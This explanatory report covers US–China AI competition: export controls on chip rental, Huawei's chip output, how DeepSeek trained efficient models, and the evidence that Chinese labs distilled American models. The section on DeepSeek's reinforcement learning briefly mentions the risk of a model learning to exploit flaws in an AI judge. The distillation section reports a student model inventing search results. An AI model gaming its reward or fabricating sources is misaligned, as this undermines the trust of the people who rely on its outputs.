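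BIS regulates the renting of advanced chips by controlling their shipment. Anyone who exports the chips to any country, or later passes them on, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it still applies when a Chinese firm rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

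Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A Chinese start-up could therefore still rent a few hundred H100s, enough to run dozens of copies of Kimi K3, but not the tens of thousands it would need to train a frontier model. ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia is more than a hundred times the threshold. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, and it also applies if an operator takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived.

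Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing access to Nvidia's next chips will worry operators that plan to expand more than those content with the chips they have. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of older rental arrangements contestable, and some operators may dispute them.

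A second part of the rule sets licence requirements by destination. It adds new ones for Malaysia and four other countries, and restores earlier ones for three groups of countries, which include Pakistan and most of the Gulf states. Because American buyers are exempt, a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers needs a licence that an American company building in Malaysia does not. This gives critics of the controls a better example than the withdrawn diffusion rule, most of which BIS formally removed at the same time.

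The rule is too new to have affected any published model, and its effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Chinese chips

If followers could make their own chips, American controls would only delay them. Huawei is China's best hope of doing so. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Huawei's Ascend 910C is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100, which is a generation or more behind the chips Nvidia now sells to American customers.

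Huawei trails Nvidia further in production than in chip design. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei could still increase its production in that case, but Nvidia's would grow much faster.

Individual sites show the same difference in scale. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

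#### Tools, yield and memory

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, but China has never been able to buy one. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These machines can still print fairly fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses this technique to make its "7-nanometre" chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips, the next major generation, at scale.

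Every additional exposure takes time and is another chance for a defect. The share of working chips is called the yield. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is:

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. AI chips are unusually large, so they suffer most. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of chips measuring 8 square centimetres would be flawless. With 0.2, only 20 percent would be. Designers can switch off the faulty parts of some chips and sell the rest, so real yields are higher than this, but the factory with more defects still gets far fewer good chips from the same silicon.

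High-bandwidth memory, also under American export controls since December 2024, is probably the tighter limit now. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that CXMT, China's main memory maker, was not yet mass-producing high-bandwidth memory.

In 2024, researchers found that TSMC of Taiwan had made a key part of Huawei's 910B processor, although Huawei had been under a strict export ban since 2020. TSMC had produced nearly three million of these parts for a Chinese design firm, and they ended up with Huawei. Each 910C chip uses two, so there were enough for up to 1.5 million chips. The American upper estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 was 200,000. If both figures are right, something other than the supply of these parts was limiting Huawei's production, most likely memory. Many "Chinese-made" chips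 therefore also contain parts made in Taiwan.

#### Signs of growing self-sufficiency

China's dependence on foreign chips is nevertheless falling in some respects. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, reports that 41 percent of the AI server chips shipped in China in 2025 were Chinese-made. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Huawei and Cambricon chips had begun to run strong open-weight models in China, and that developers were starting to train some models on domestic chips. It suggested that the export controls had accelerated Chinese chip production, but showed only that the two had happened together.

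The 41 percent figure counts chips rather than computing power, and most Chinese chips are weaker than an H100. The share can also rise simply because Nvidia is selling less. Developers have moved training to Chinese chips much more slowly than inference. Of the 22 notable models that WireScreen counts as built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. One reason is that most Chinese developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives that do not work with one another.

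Chinese factories have kept adding equipment. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, because the rules left most Chinese factories free to buy them. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. The committee also cites reports that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines and that a second company, Huali, was preparing a 7-nanometre production line in Shanghai.

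These purchases will probably increase the supply of Chinese processors over the next few years, but they do not solve the shortage of memory. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), still described compute as scarce in China in August 2026 and attributed the scarcity to American, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools.

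The controls have come close to achieving in hardware what Sullivan asked for in 2022. Huawei is improving, but its output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's. Critics of the controls fear the same pattern in AI models. BOFIT thinks Chinese firms have responded to the shortage with their own innovations.

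## How DeepSeek trained strong models with less compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version with slower chip-to-chip links that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. xAI had about 50 times as many chips in a single data centre. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's methods, four of which explain how such a small cluster was enough.

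### Four savings in DeepSeek-V3

#### Sparse experts

The most basic limit on training is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is about six per active parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but like Kimi K3 it is a mixture of experts, and only 37 billion are active for any one token. In most layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses.

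6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, puts the full compute needed to train the model at 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and needs 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many.

A sparse model wastes chips if some experts are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead made an expert slightly less likely to be picked after each training step in which it was overloaded, and more likely after each step in which it was underused.

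#### Compressed attention memory

A model writing an answer refers back to all the earlier tokens. The chips store a set of numbers for each token in the key-value cache so they don't have to recalculate those numbers every time. In long conversations this cache fills the memory, and the chips spend more time reading it than calculating.

V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 "attention heads" that look back over the text in different ways. Storing everything the heads need would take 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache takes:

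(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B saves memory by having several attention heads share the same numbers, but it still needs 516,096 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes up 66 gigabytes in Llama and 9 in DeepSeek's V3. V3's lower memory use helps mainly with inference, because the same chips can serve more users at once. It also reduces the chip time needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write millions of long answers.

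#### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits doubles a chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory each number takes, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Developers scale the numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single unusually large number can then cause many small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an outlier could affect only its own group or block.

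The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely. In DeepSeek's test, sums of 4,096 products were off by as much as 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive calculations, including attention, in 16 or 32 bits. It tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training.

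#### Overlapping communication with calculation

Using only a few experts for each token reduces computation but requires chips to exchange more data. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the right chips and back. The links carried 160 gigabytes per second within a server and only 50 between servers. Communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

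DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds two streams of data through the model from opposite ends. While a chip calculates for one stream, it sends and receives data for the other. A step then takes roughly as long as the slower of calculation and communication, instead of the sum of both. With the two taking about equal time, this nearly halves the length of a step.

DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers and sent its data to each server only once. Faster links inside the server then passed the data on. Handling this traffic took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, leaving fewer for arithmetic.

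This saving is the one most closely tied to the controls, because the October 2022 rule is why the H800 had slower links within a server. But the bigger bottleneck was between servers, where DeepSeek used the same 400-gigabit network equipment that developers commonly used with unrestricted H100s.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

V3 answered questions without long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model by having it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. In the first version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward based on whether its final result matched the known solution or its code passed a set of tests. The program also rewarded answers that kept the reasoning separate from the result.

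The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at each step. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

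This method doesn't require people to write out example solutions. The older standard method trains a second model to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO saves compute by using the group's average score instead. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because the model being trained could have learned to exploit the judge's flaws, and retraining the judge would have used more compute.

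R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, in 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Part of the compute therefore moved from training to inference, where a developer needs it again for every question.

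R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added more rounds of training, including some on writing and general questions.

The method works best where a program can check the answer. R1's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3. R1 solved 49 percent of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 42 percent for V3. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to a lack of suitable training tasks in software engineering.

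### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek published the chip hours for both models and assumed a rental price of $2 per H800 hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero and R1, added to V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

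The 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. A competent team can reach that speed, so V3's final run can be explained without assuming a larger, hidden cluster. However, the estimate depends on DeepSeek's own count of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which outsiders cannot check.

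The $5.576 million is the price of one successful run, and DeepSeek said so. It excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, its algorithms and its data. It also left out:

- Staff, for whom DeepSeek gave no figure.
- The cluster. DeepSeek used its own chips, and at about $40,000 each, including a share of the server, 2,048 of them would cost $82 million, or 15 times the published sum.
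- The reasoning model that helped to train V3. The 5,000 hours of post-training used material from an early model in the R1 series, and the total does not include that model's own training.

The $294,000 figure for R1 is even easier to misread, because it excludes the cost of DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s and the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on.

Epoch AI found that final runs also made up a minority of research computing costs at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. That figure covers a year of research, while V3's $5.6 million covers a single run, so the ratio between them doesn't show that DeepSeek was about 900 times as efficient.

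### V4 and Huawei's chips

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rule of six operations per active parameter gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times as much as V3. At V3's speed and price, the run would have taken nearly 8 million H800 hours and cost about $16 million.

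V4's main new saving is in handling long texts. According to LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, some layers merge every four tokens in the cache into one entry and then use only the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the calculation per token and 10 percent of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed.

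DeepSeek also improved on V3's method of hiding the time chips spend communicating. It now divides the experts into small waves, and a chip starts calculating for one wave while data for the next is still arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as running the steps separately. DeepSeek calculated that with V4 Pro's design, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links would add little. A chip control that limits only link speed, as the H800's did in practice, would therefore hinder a developer using these methods less.

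DeepSeek tested the wave method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but it is less clear which chips it used to train V4. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller version, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reported that the split between the two was unknown.

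Huawei's confirmed contribution was small. Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if Huawei's chips had performed all of these, they would have supplied only a fifth of the compute used to train the two models.

Huawei's role in inference is better documented. The company said its Ascend 950 clusters fully supported V4 within hours of the release, and SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei had demonstrated the model running on its chips from the first day. V4 also runs on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

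### Training compute compared

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models and gives its confidence in each estimate. The capability scores below slightly predate the September 2026 scores and differ from them by about a point.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
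| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 update | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
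| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

The main Chinese open-weight models of 2025, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, each took between 3.4 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Their scores still rose by about 6 points between January and November. Because compute stayed about the same, almost all of that gain came from better methods and data, including whatever the developers learned from other companies' models.

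More compute did not guarantee a much better model. xAI used about a hundred times as much for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for V3, but Grok 3 scored only 2 points higher.

#### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 is the most striking case. It scored just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 173 days earlier, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eleventh of GPT-5's total. Moonshot's own figures support the estimate. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained the older Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. K2 had already trained on 15.5 trillion, with 32 billion parameters active:

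6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion = 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations

Some of the difference is ordinary algorithmic progress, in which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A widely used estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Over 173 days that gives a factor of 3^(173/365), or about 1.7, which leaves a factor of nearly seven to explain.

The threefold rate, however, describes the years before reasoning models, when the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 since. If algorithmic progress sped up in the same proportion, the compute requirement would now be falling by 3^(14/6), or thirteenfold, each year. That is probably too high, because developers also began using more compute, both in training and for each answer. The true rate is probably between threefold and thirteenfold.

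The next table applies both rates to Kimi K2.5 and to two other pairs of models. In each pair, the later model scored slightly lower than the earlier one.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between | Compute ratio | Left to explain at 3× a year | Left to explain at 13× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
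| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

At the faster rate, V4 Pro used about as much compute as expected. Kimi K2.5 still used less than expected, but errors in the estimates could account for much of that difference. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". If the true figure were a third as large, the factor of 6.8 would fall to 2.3, and if it were three times as large, the factor would rise to 20.

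The estimate for Kimi K2.5 also seems to leave out post-training. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations higher than the main training run would require, presumably because it includes the extra reasoning training. Adding the same amount to Kimi K2.5 would reduce the factor from 6.8 to about 5.6.

Other explanations concern the training data. A developer can save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, and can inflate its scores by tuning to public benchmarks, but a count of the operations used in training doesn't measure either effect.

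The third pair shows that Chinese developers are not the only ones to make such savings. OpenAI had far more chips than any of them, yet its gpt-oss-120b came within 2 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about a seventh of the compute. OpenAI could train the model on answers from its own larger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better algorithms. But it does show that a company can build an efficient model without being short of chips.

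### Whether scarcity drove the efficiency

Analysts drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's success. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that scarcity had spurred efficiency, so the controls had helped produce the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Others at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) replied that DeepSeek had relied on chips bought before the rules tightened. They also noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the chip embargo his main constraint.

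The technical record gives the scarcity argument some support. DeepSeek put great effort into moving data between H800s, even writing low-level instructions for the chips by hand. A company with faster links would have had less reason to do so. Zhao and colleagues also describe choosing V3's design to fit the hardware's limits.

But most of the savings would have been useful however many chips DeepSeek had. Cheaper training lets a company with plenty of chips build a better model for the same money, so American developers had good reasons to look for the same savings. Google researchers had described a large mixture-of-experts model, GShard, by 2021, before the first controls, and DeepSeek had already used sparse experts and the compressed cache in V2. Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on first, and may have made it work faster, but there is little evidence that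 the main ideas depended on scarcity.

The point about earlier chips has held up well, and not only for DeepSeek. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* quotes Moonshot as saying it also trained that model on H800s. Nvidia had lost the right to sell them to China more than two years before Kimi K2.5 came out. Moonshot may have bought its chips legally, rented them or got them some other way, but the model shows how long a chip can stay useful after a ban. So the full effect of the October 2023 rule could take years to appear.

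Liang's complaint is compatible with his company's efficiency. Better methods multiply the value of each chip, so a developer with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much with the same methods. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could copy them. Efficiency can therefore let a follower keep improving on a fixed supply of chips, as Chinese developers did in 2025, without giving it a lasting advantage over a leader with more chips. DeepSeek also roughly tripled its training compute between V3 and V4 Pro, so it did not rely on efficiency alone.

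## How much distillation from American models contributes

A count of training operations leaves out the compute a developer can save through distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student's developer benefits from the compute that went into the teacher without paying for it. If the main teachers are American models, Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips by benefiting from work done on American companies' chips, and those companies could slow them down by cutting off access to the models.

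### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher, and throws out weak answers. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, and another model can grade the rest. The developer then trains the student to predict the answers that passed, word by word, as in ordinary training.

How much a student model learns from a teacher model depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. *ReAD* (2026) compared training on the final answer alone, on the reasoning plus the answer, and on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" originally meant matching those probabilities. Today it usually means training on text.

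Suppose a teacher would continue "The patient should" with "rest" 60 percent of the time, "drink" 30 percent and "walk" 10 percent. A written answer contains only one of these words, perhaps "rest". If q is the student's probability for a word, training on that text minimises:

−log q(rest)

Training on the full probabilities minimises:

−0.6 log q(rest) − 0.3 log q(drink) − 0.1 log q(walk)

This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities are also 60, 30 and 10 percent, so one example teaches the student all three options and how likely each is. A developer with only text would need many answers to the same question to teach the student as much.

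Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its probabilities. The owner of a closed model can do the same, but other users usually get only text. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) notes that these users can send the model prompts but cannot intervene in how it picks its words. With many closed models, they also see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, which leaves them with less to train on.

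### What Chinese documents describe

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare training material (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Government policy encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not direct companies to distil American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

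*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows what a student model can gain. The researchers selected about 5,000 mathematics answers containing reflection and self-correction from OpenAI's o1 models. They translated these into Chinese with another OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

| Test | Before | After |
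|---|---|---|
| General questions from Auto-J | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions from LIMA | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false assumptions in Chinese questions | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Facts, SimpleQA | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, Chinese SimpleQA | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Facts, ChineseFactEval | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, WildSafety | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student model improved on general questions although all its new training examples were mathematical. It seems to have learned to answer more thoroughly, but not to have learned new facts. Its longer reasoning also led it to invent search results. The gains on general questions are less certain than they look, because they come from three experts' ratings of only 100 answers, and the experts may have preferred longer ones.

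In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a mathematics model on answers from o1-mini. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, one more than o1-preview, and the researchers claimed in their paper's subtitle to have surpassed that model. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the new model did not surpass o1-mini. On the same problems, o1-mini solved 21.

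Reuters also found that Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in other languages for small Qwen models. These documents show that the practice is common and that many researchers do not hide it, but they give little indication of how much it has contributed to the best Chinese models.

### The accusations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a request and a reply) with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, it told American senators that Alibaba had generated nearly 29 million in about two months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published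 in September, add up to about 190 million, four-fifths of them from Alibaba.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

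Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies accessed Claude mainly through resellers with large networks of fake accounts. Distillation is legal and common, and American developers distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train a competing model without permission.

Outsiders cannot check the counts, and Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. Reuters reported that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique.

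#### What 190 million exchanges could teach

Many of these exchanges never became training examples. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Coding agents also inflate the count because they send a new request after nearly every step of a task.

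Even so, the numbers are large for this kind of training. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the first round of fine-tuning takes on the order of a million prompts with high-quality answers. If only one in a hundred of Alibaba's exchanges became a training example, the company would have had 1.5 million examples. In February, Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much, but the July count was 80 times as high.

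The exchanges could not have replaced the main training run, though. If each reply contained 2,000 tokens, all 190 million would come to 380 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro.

#### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim two months later in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that his company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July.

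Xian's reply is not conclusive. Anthropic restored its two most advanced models on 1 July, after the government-ordered withdrawal, but testers had already scored Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot may have had a little more time. Fine-tuning can also be quick. The post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have taken three days on the 2,048 chips used to train V3. But Moonshot would also have had to collect and filter Fable 5's answers and test the resulting model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

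Anthropic's account also suggests that if Kimi K3 learned from Claude, it was more likely from Opus than from Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, which appears to be an attempt by Z.ai.

Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited a new design that makes scaling up about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. He also said a new training algorithm got as much from 20 trillion tokens as other methods would from 40 trillion. National Business Daily's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026) adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing the model openly, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. However, a model can have an original design and still train partly on Claude's answers. Huang also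 spoke before Anthropic reported the 23 million exchanges.

The agencies' advisory is unreliable about which models were used to train which others. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 that year, which could explain why the list includes some models newer than the original versions, but GPT-5 came out after the period the agencies gave.

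### What students gain in experiments

Experiments can compare a model before and after distillation, but most have used models far smaller than Kimi K3. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning from three closed models and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
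| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teachers' reasoning accounted for nearly all the gain on the easier problems but added only 1 to 5 points on the harder ones, where most of the gain came from plain answers. The student started close to zero, which suggests that it was not answering in the expected format, so some of the improvement probably came from learning that format.

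Student models that are already well trained gain less from distillation and can get worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) distilled reasoning into Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. In most of the combinations tested, the student did worse at mathematics than before distillation. Earlier studies missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another.

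A stronger teacher also does not always help a student more. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters wrote its own answers and a stronger model scored them token by token. Two teachers that were far better at difficult computer science problems both lowered the student's score. Even after the student was prepared with 1,110 of one teacher's answers, further scoring by that teacher brought no measurable gain. The paper concludes that a teacher whose way of answering is close to the student's helps more than a stronger but more distant one. Lambert reports that developers of fully open models have also struggled to replace their old teachers with stronger ones.

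Some skills carry over to new tasks. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let two small student models consult a closed model during long tasks, then trained them by scoring their own attempts. Without further help, the students gained 4.9 and 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks they had not trained on, and 5.3 and 4.4 points on the software test SWE-Bench Pro. Training a student to imitate the closed model's replies instead left it 4.4 points lower on the original tasks.

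#### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. That is true of pure imitation, since a perfect copy would be exactly as good as the original. But filtering can raise the limit. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40 percent of the time, and a developer asks for eight independent answers to each problem. The chance of at least one correct answer is:

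1 − 0.6⁸ = 98 percent

A student trained only on the correct answers could solve more than 40 percent of the problems. This works only if the developer can tell which answers are right, and the student learns nothing from problems the teacher never solves.

The student's own capacity matters too. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) built a teacher by calling a model with 1.7 billion parameters up to 85 times on each problem, then trained students to do the same work alone. A student of the same size never caught up with this teacher, even with all its parameters retrained, but one with 4 billion parameters passed it. To pass its teacher, a follower therefore needs a strong model of its own first, and building one takes most of the compute.

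### Kimi K3's weakness in hacking

Kimi K3 matched leading American models in web design but scored only 32 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench, where the best of them scored 76 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of ordinary programming but little advanced hacking. The British and American testers had switched those filters off, so they measured a skill that a developer could not easily have copied through distillation.

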